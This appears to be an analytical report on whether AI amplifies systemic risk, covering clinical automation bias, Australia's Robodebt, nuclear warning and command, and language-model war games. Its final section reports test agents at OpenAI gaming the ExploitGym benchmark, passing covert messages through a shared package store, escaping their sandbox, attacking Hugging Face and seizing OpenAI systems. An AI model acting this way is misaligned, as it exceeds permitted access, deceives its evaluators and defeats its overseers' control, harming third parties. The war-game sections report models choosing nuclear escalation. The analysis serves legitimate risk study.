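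These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so some questions may have been confusing enough to make both the wrong answer and its citation look plausible. Still, the result is a problem for the common proposal that AI should show its evidence so people can check it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Jabbour and colleagues, who similarly found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

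The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better, on average, by always accepting its answer. If they had always known when to accept its answer and when to keep their own, they would have reached 94%. They more often rejected correct advice (61 cases) than gave up a right answer for a wrong one (17 cases).

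When a doctor and an AI make the same error, the AI may not have influenced the doctor. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those readings, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. They changed from right to wrong in only 12. Counting all 93 shared errors as automation bias would therefore overstate it almost eightfold.

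Studies that use written cases and image sets may also exaggerate how far doctors follow AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor can adopt a wrong diagnosis without copying any words.

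### When the machine helps

Large trials of narrow tasks have found clear benefits. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard breast screening, with two radiologists reading each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the program did not appear to be finding some tumours at the expense of others. In another trial, of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it.

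The MASAI trial also supports the second premise, that AI increases automation, because radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez describes a more automated system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result.

Results for open-ended diagnosis are less consistent. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did diagnose better with AI than with conventional resources, but again were not clearly better than the AI alone.

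So the third premise, that more automation makes harm more likely or more severe, does not hold for everyday accuracy in these trials. A trial of ordinary screening cannot show whether it holds for rare failures. MASAI did not test what happens when a faulty update reaches every clinic, or how well radiologists would read scans unaided after ten years of using the software.

### Colonoscopy after AI

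A much-discussed study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at what happens when doctors go back to working without AI. It covered colonoscopies performed by experienced doctors at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, around the time the centres began using AI routinely. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall.

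The study compared different patients before and after, and it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors may have found less because they were busier. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents that study as a sign that doctors learn from the software over time.

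Even if AI caused the Polish decline, a few months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth, and so searched less actively without it. That habit might disappear after a week of unaided work, whereas a trainee who had never learned to search would need much longer.

Care can still improve overall despite a loss of this kind. Suppose the software adds ten percentage points to the detection rate when it is running, and the habit of using it subtracts six when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit as long as the software runs in more than 37.5% of procedures. The loss falls on those examined when it is off, and if every clinic has the same supplier, an outage would put all their patients in that position on the same day.

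### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much damage simple automation can do even when it doesn't use AI. The benefits agency, Centrelink, paid people according to what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office had only their annual income. Before the scheme, when the two sets of records disagreed, a Centrelink officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. This manual work limited the agency to about 20,000 cases a year.

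Robodebt removed the officer from the process. A program compared the records and sent the person a request to explain any difference. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the program spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week.

The averaging rule fails for anyone whose income varies. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. The student's average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It then bills the student A$5,850, although the student owes nothing.

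In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Automation bias explains little of this, because many people saw the error. A royal commission later established that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Front-line staff objected once the scheme was running. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The people who understood the problem had no authority to stop the program, unlike the sailors who can halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier.

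The scheme is therefore a useful baseline. A single rule produced the same error across the country for four years, even though there was plenty of time to intervene. Anyone who blames AI for a similar failure needs to show that AI made it worse than a spreadsheet formula would have.

### What a learning system would have changed

A program trained on the officers' old investigations could have learned from the payslips in those files that a mismatch means little for students and casual workers, and so could have sent fewer false demands. A language model could also have read the payslips people sent in and requested missing ones from employers, restoring at low cost some of the checking that Robodebt removed.

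But if the agency had trained the program on Robodebt's own results, the program would have learned to repeat the scheme's mistakes. Many people paid because they could not prove they owed nothing, and a program that treated every paid debt as correct would have flagged more people like them. The fault would also have been harder to prove. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that averaging was wrong, but they could not have checked a risk score that way. A program that was wrong about 20,000 people instead of 400,000 would have done far less harm, but it might have lasted longer because fewer people would have complained.

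The Dutch tax authority used a learning system to pick out childcare benefit claims for inspection. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official reviewed each high-risk claim but received no explanation of the score. The official therefore had little basis for checking it. By contrast, once Robodebt's method became public, its victims knew how the program had calculated their debts. A learning system can thus weaken people's ability to object even where a person still signs the decision.

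### Wrong-way risk

In finance, wrong-way risk means that exposure to a danger grows as the danger grows. A bank faces it if it buys insurance against a market crash from a company that the crash would bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to AI that people learn to trust in ordinary times but that is least reliable in a crisis. They compare AI's growing responsibilities to the Peter principle, by which organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do.

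Made-up figures for 10,000 decisions, ten of them in rare emergencies, show why a good record can mislead:

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,990 routine decisions | 100 | 300 |
| Errors in ten emergency decisions | 4 | 2.5 |
| Overall error rate | 1.0% | 3.0% |

A manager who compares overall records will choose the AI, because it makes a third as many errors. But the AI does more harm in total if an emergency error is more than about 133 times as harmful as a routine one, which is easily possible for a bank that could fail in a crisis. The manager also could not learn from experience that the AI is worse in emergencies, because ten emergencies are too few to distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 25%.

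Software that is accurate on routine cases also makes people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore reduce its errors while making the person checking more likely to miss each one that remains.

AI is not necessarily worse than people at judging rare cases. A disease that a doctor sees once in a career may appear hundreds of times in the texts a model learned from. Chanda and colleagues found that access to medical texts improved models' answers most in some of the less common categories of skin disease. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial crises are different because their outcome depends on what politicians and central bankers decide. These officials often keep their intentions vague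 and may not know what they would do, so no dataset can contain that information. Human bankers don't have it either, but they can call the central bank and ask.

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that banks would keep a promise to leave important decisions to people, since a firm that removes the human step can act faster than its rivals. Even a bank that kept this safeguard would face Bainbridge's problem, because the people it called on in a crisis would be out of practice after years of watching a machine do their job.

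### Deference to experts and rules

People also defer to senior colleagues, consultants and written procedures, so reliance on AI may be a new form of an old weakness. The experiments largely support this objection. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the most persuasive adviser was the human analyst with extensive testing, and the cadets changed their answers almost equally often for AI (6.5% of the time) and for people (6.1%). Robodebt's managers also deferred to a rule simple enough to work out on paper.

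Cecchetti and colleagues review research suggesting that people are slower to trust an algorithm than a person, but then tend to trust it blindly, and forgive it less readily once they learn of an error. If so, trust in a widely used system could stay too high for years and then collapse everywhere after one publicised failure, leaving institutions without a tool they had come to need.

*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) presents a formula that treats reliance on machines as an amplifier of existing risk. The formula multiplies a system's estimated risk by a factor of up to 2, depending on how well the machine, its operators and the organisation fit together. Trained operators and a strong safety culture bring the factor below 1, while untrained operators and pressure for speed raise it above 1. The paper offers no data to support the upper limit. The formula also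 cannot test whether reliance amplifies existing risks or creates new ones, because the factor can raise the estimated risk of accidents an engineer has already listed but cannot add an accident missing from the list.

### How individual reliance becomes systemic

A model shared by hundreds of hospitals can give them all the same bad advice, whereas a senior doctor's bad advice misleads one hospital. The systemic risk therefore depends on whether anyone notices the error and can warn the other hospitals.

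Suppose ten hospitals receive the same wrong recommendation, and at each one, a doctor who would otherwise have been right must decide whether to follow it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, such doctors resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time. If the ten decide independently, the chance that all of them follow it is 0.35¹⁰, or about one in 36,000. If the advice comes with a citation that seems to support it, resistance falls to about 35%, and the chance that all ten follow it rises to 0.65¹⁰, or about one in 74. The average number of doctors misled rises only from 3.5 to 6.5, but a unanimous mistake becomes almost 500 times as likely. The 35% figure is based on only 23 decisions, so the exact multiple is very uncertain. Real doctors would also be less independent, since they trained on similar material and would see the same citation.

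One doctor's objection protects patients at the other nine hospitals only if it reaches someone who can correct the model. If the doctor only overrules the advice for one patient, the model will repeat the mistake elsewhere. Robodebt's tribunal rulings had the same limited effect. People who object therefore need authority that extends beyond the individual case, but few hospitals could arrange this alone when an outside company runs the model.

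Reliance can also remove the people who would take over if the software failed. If a screening service used the 44% reduction in workload reported in MASAI to cut its radiologists from 100 to 56, patients would notice nothing while the software worked. If it failed, the remaining 56 would have to do the work of 100, and each round of screening would take almost 80% longer even if none had lost any skill. The service could not quickly hire replacements, because radiologists take years to train and other services with the same supplier would be trying to hire them too.

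A service could come close to the complete dependence on AI that Cecchetti and colleagues describe without ever deciding to, as experienced staff retire and their replacements learn the job with the software always on. Its accuracy figures would not show this dependence. The service could find out how much its staff can still do by switching the software off for a day, but it would have to do so while some of them still remember how to work without it.

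## Nuclear warning and military decisions

Missile warning systems have to run all the time, so they can't be switched off for a day to see how staff manage without them, as a screening clinic's software can. They have also never faced a real nuclear attack. False alarms have been the closest thing to a test, and three famous ones, in 1979, 1980 and 1983, provide a baseline for the risk without AI.

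### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computer. Fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radar stations directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

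On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, the displays at different command posts didn't match, and the sensors showed no missiles. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. A device constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to prove that the communication links worked, and the chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos.

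On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one US missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer responsible for passing warnings up the chain of command, reported a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. His superiors could have waited for the radars, so it is unclear what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

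A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. In all three cases, people used the few minutes they had to check the alarm against something the fault could not have affected. In 1979 and 1980 this was the raw sensor data, and in 1983 it was Petrov's own idea of what an attack would look like. Relations were very tense in 1983, but people were also lucky that none of the alarms came during a direct confrontation like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when officers might have been readier to believe them.

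### Why a false alarm can matter

A false alarm is dangerous mainly because of how a government plans to respond to a real attack. The United States and Russia can both launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before the enemy's arrive. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, so a leader who waits may lose them. A government that planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its soil could wait out any false alarm, but it would need weapons that could survive the attack, such as missiles on submarines.

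Fear of a first strike works much like fear of a bank run. If each side thinks the other may be about to attack, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war.

Another old weakness is what strategists call entanglement, where radars, satellites and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If a country bombs an enemy radar to protect its aircraft, the enemy might mistake this for the first step in an attack on its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that some entanglement is inevitable, because nuclear missions need support from conventional forces. The Pentagon's plan for its conventional command networks makes integration with nuclear command a main goal, "where appropriate".

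### From the sensor to the target

AI could change how well each side can find the other's nuclear weapons, and so affect a crisis long before anyone considers a launch. The Arms Control Association expects mobile land-based missile launchers to become vulnerable before submarines do. Drone swarms could search for launchers while algorithms sort through radar, satellite and electronic data, but the sensors needed to search an ocean are still immature.

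Suppose a country relies on 50 mobile launchers, and its enemy has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one:

| Chance of losing each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |

Increasing the share of a country's missile launchers that an attacker can find from 50% to 90% changes little, because the prospect of even a few surviving missiles would deter most attackers. A further increase to 99% could destroy the country's deterrent. The danger may be greater still, because crews hide their launchers in similar ways, and an algorithm that learned to spot one might find them all.

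A government that feared this might put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning, according to the Arms Control Association. Better sensors on one side would then make the other side's false alarms more dangerous.

When sensors detect something, analysts must decide whether it is an attack. AI might well have recognised the sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites. But it would have to learn from simulations what a nuclear attack looks like, and the Arms Control Association warns that it might learn patterns found only in simulations. It could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a warning, for the start of an all-out attack.

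AI could also remove the independent check that ended the 1979 alarm. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false warning on one day in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will give a false warning on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the same AI model interprets data from both, and a tenth of each system's false warnings come from model errors that affect both at once, both will report a false attack on the same day about once in 27 years. Officers would find such a warning especially convincing because two systems would appear to confirm it.

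AI can also influence which responses commanders consider. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Planning software could also misjudge how an enemy would interpret a strike. Military staff are supposed to check whether a conventional target also serves nuclear forces, but the Arms Control Association fears that nobody will do this reliably if both the planning software and the weapons are partly autonomous.

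### AI in the war with Iran

Armed forces already use AI on a large scale in conventional targeting. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. US and Israeli forces used AI to analyse possible targets and divide them up for attack, and Iran used it to track ships and helicopters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a March *Washington Post* report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was central to the US campaign. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's state security minister cited AI-directed strikes in this war as evidence that AI now plays a key role in combat.

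Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war provides no evidence of how a nuclear-armed country would react to attacks at this rate. If one strike in 1,000 mistakenly hit a site used by nuclear forces, 10,000 strikes would include about ten such mistakes. If AI lets an army strike more targets, it makes these mistakes more likely even when it chooses targets as well as people do, and it leaves both sides less time to explain or understand each one.

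Kimball cites an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear-related infrastructure in 2025 as an example of this danger. He doesn't show that AI selected the target, so the case is better evidence that entanglement is a problem than that AI makes it worse.

### Inside and outside nuclear command

An AI system can influence a nuclear decision without authority to launch a missile. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) separates the authority to make nuclear decisions from the communications, equipment and procedures that carry them out. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing images with AI. He writes that the Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear communications and control, and that a vast number of other networks and sensors feed into them.

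He thinks that AI in these surrounding systems may be a more immediate risk than AI in command of missiles. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence about troop movements, and a colleague might then use that summary in a report for the president. Nobody reading the report may know that AI had any part in it, so even a president who would never take advice from AI could base a decision on its output.

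It is unclear how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball wrote that the United States, China and Russia were racing to do something very similar. Shanahan and Kimball may define nuclear command differently. Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept authority. If that includes assessing warnings, AI could shorten a nuclear decision even if people still make it, as promised.

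### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is only the last step. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026. Taken literally, this broader wording also covers the assessment of warnings. But an officer who passes on an AI summary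 with no way to check it is still involved.

Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because these phrases have no clear legal definition. As of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not actively discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

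The United Nations General Assembly voted in December 2025 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although they had made much the same promise. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* says the nuclear powers thought the wording was vague enough to restrict military development, but Pravda.Ru is a weak source on the motives of Western governments.

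Further talks in 2026 produced no binding agreement. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither measure includes enforcement or verification. In December, 75 states called for nuclear weapons to remain fully under human control, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). They were meeting to review the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and all nine states thought to have such weapons did not attend.

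### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what AI might recommend in a crisis by having language models play war games. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

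*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

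At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but the game included random accidents that made a move more extreme than the player intended, and two of these pushed GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model made a concession, although eight of the available moves were concessions or forms of surrender. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

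GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. The deadline told the model when the game would end but didn't reduce the time it had to think, so this result doesn't show that time pressure makes AI more dangerous. A player about to lose has little reason to hold back on the last turn. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

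Under the game's rules, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won. Escalating was therefore often a good way to win, whoever was playing.

Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of a continuing game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

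Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap may be due to the rules, the different models or how each side reacts to the other.

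Jensen and colleagues also found that the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A general who asked a model for advice only once would not know that it might answer differently the next time.

### Compared with whom?

Only AI models played Payne's game, so the results are not evidence that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, or that it amplifies the risk. The models' rate of 95% would be a slight increase if people playing by the same rules used nuclear weapons in 90% of games, but an enormous one if they used them in 5%. AI Frontiers nevertheless describes as accurate a *New York Post* headline that said AI models were more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts".

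History is not a good substitute for human players. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but leaders in real crises, unlike players in a game, know that millions of people could die. People do escalate in games. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, Proud Prophet, a 1983 US war game that involved senior officials, ended in a full nuclear exchange. Payne also acknowledges that the historical record is short and includes only crises that ended without nuclear use.

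In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams, each advising the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They also asked three language models to simulate such teams. The teams could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, but the more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9, respectively.

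The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. Telling the models that their players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their behaviour, so the models were poor stand-ins for particular people. The models are also old, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the ones that armed forces now use would behave.

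Even a human comparison of this kind would leave out the most realistic case, in which people make the decision after AI has helped them understand the situation. To test that, researchers could run military teams through a simulated crisis that includes a false alarm, give half of them an AI assistant, and see which teams catch it. A model that recommends fewer attacks than officers do could still make a team more dangerous if it led the team to believe the alarm was real.

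### Will leaders listen to machines?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to give AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, because political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives. There is also no training data from real nuclear wars, and an enemy might be able to deceive the system. China's armed forces have published more than 9,000 requests for AI-related projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions, though a country would be unlikely to publish its most secret plans. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* agrees that leaders would refuse to give AI this power, so it considers Biden and Xi's promise to keep humans in control of the decision an easy one to make.

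This argument is probably right about launch authority, but governments have been willing to automate more than it suggests. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated, Perimeter could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions. By most accounts, those officers still had to decide whether to launch. The argument also does not address Shanahan's concern about AI that shapes the information leaders receive, since leaders cannot refuse AI advice if they do not know it came from AI.

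AI Frontiers does argue that AI makes nuclear war more likely in other ways. Countries may race to acquire it and misjudge one another's progress, as the United States did in the 1950s when it wrongly believed it had fallen behind in bombers and missiles. AI may also help steer hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre around radar and cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. This would continue a trend that began long before AI, when missiles replaced bombers that took hours to arrive. However, satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glide weapon, so a country would know that something was coming even if it could not tell where.

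### Whether better warning buys time

AI could also give leaders more time. Shanahan lists better early warning among its possible benefits, along with more consistent tracking of an enemy's forces and better ways to check that countries are obeying arms control agreements. But he expects the dangers of faster decisions to outweigh these benefits.

How much time a leader has depends on the time between the first warning and the missile's arrival, minus the time needed to assess the warning and send orders to the forces. Suppose that sending orders takes five minutes, that staff need eight minutes to assess a warning, and that AI needs only two:

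| | Leader's time if the warning comes 30 minutes before impact | Leader's time if it comes 12 minutes before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assess the warning | 17 minutes | None |
| AI assesses the warning | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

With 30 minutes' warning, AI gives the leader six more minutes to make sure the attack is real, which should make a mistake less likely. With 12 minutes' warning, AI may make a mistake more likely. Without AI, the leader cannot launch before the missile arrives and has to rely on weapons that survive, so a false alarm would pass before anyone could act on it. With AI, the leader has five minutes to launch on warning and could start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

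Faster warning is therefore safer only if leaders use the extra time to check the warning, or have no plans to launch on warning. A government could lose the benefit if it relied on the faster assessment and gave up slower, separate checks.

### When amplification is enough

Some people who worry about AI in nuclear command think it would add new weaknesses. Shanahan warns that several AI models working together may behave in ways that nobody designed or predicted, and the Arms Control Association says that complex software can fail in new ways. The 1980 false alarm is a partial precedent, because nobody had expected a message about zero missiles to turn into a report of an attack. But engineers could trace that fault to a single chip, whereas they might never find out exactly why a learning system had made a similar mistake. An enemy who had tampered with the system's training data might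 also be able to choose when the mistake occurred.

Even so, most of the paths to nuclear war described here depend on weaknesses that existed before AI. If a country does not launch on warning, a false alarm from an AI system cannot provoke it into firing before the mistake becomes clear. If its nuclear forces have their own radars and command posts, an AI-planned strike on its conventional forces is less likely to look like the start of a nuclear attack. Both cases support the fourth premise, that AI's own faults cause systemic harm only through existing vulnerabilities. Better tracking of launchers and submarines is harder to reconcile with this premise because it could expose a country that had felt secure to a first strike. That vulnerability would be new to the country, although nuclear planners have feared it since the 1950s.

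AI could make nuclear war much more likely even if it only amplified existing risks. Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, but suppose it is one in 1,000 without AI. The chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years would then be about 5%. If AI doubled the yearly risk without adding any new weaknesses, the 50-year chance would be almost 10%.

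## The case that AI creates new vulnerabilities

The fourth premise, that AI's own faults cause systemic harm only through weaknesses that already existed, has so far been tested in fairly easy cases. A diagnostic model or a missile-warning program produces an output, and the surrounding system determines how far a mistake in it can spread. An AI agent chooses its own next action, so it might find or create a path to systemic harm that nobody had identified.

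Agents might act together in ways nobody designed, pursue objectives nobody intended, follow instructions that an outsider planted in what they read, or behave differently in use than in testing. One incident in July 2026 offers evidence on all four.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

During a test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI wanted to know how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran tens of thousands of agents on separate machines with no direct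 internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. The test's creators estimated the share at 30–40%, and OpenAI reported 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Every machine could download software packages from the same internal store, and the agents discovered that they could also leave messages there.

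*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, but they stated that they had noted any important removals. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

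Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found, however, that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task. The agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have passed immediately by submitting the flags they already had.

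### Warnings that OpenAI missed

The agents' behaviour had developed over two months, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the store during training, and used them to reach the internet | One team noticed |
| 27 June | Searched the internal network for ways in | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
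| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and restarted the tests with a new copy |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alarm sounded, and staff stopped the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face |

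Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

An ordinary security audit would have found most of the weaknesses that let the agents out. Many machines used the same password for the store. Either the staff who investigated the alarms did not tell their managers what the messages between agents might mean, or the managers did not understand. Hugging Face users had left their passwords in public view, and one agent found 14 in a single dataset. Several of the faults had appeared before, as at Three Mile Island. OpenAI wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite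 the rules of security intrusions" but greatly increase what an attacker can do, which is close to the claim that AI amplifies existing risks.

The experiment that could refute the fourth premise is to remove the known weaknesses, keep the AI and see whether the harm stops. OpenAI's repairs in early July also came close to this experiment. OpenAI withdrew the shared password from new tests, blocked the faulty functions and erased the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had found another way to leave messages in the store.

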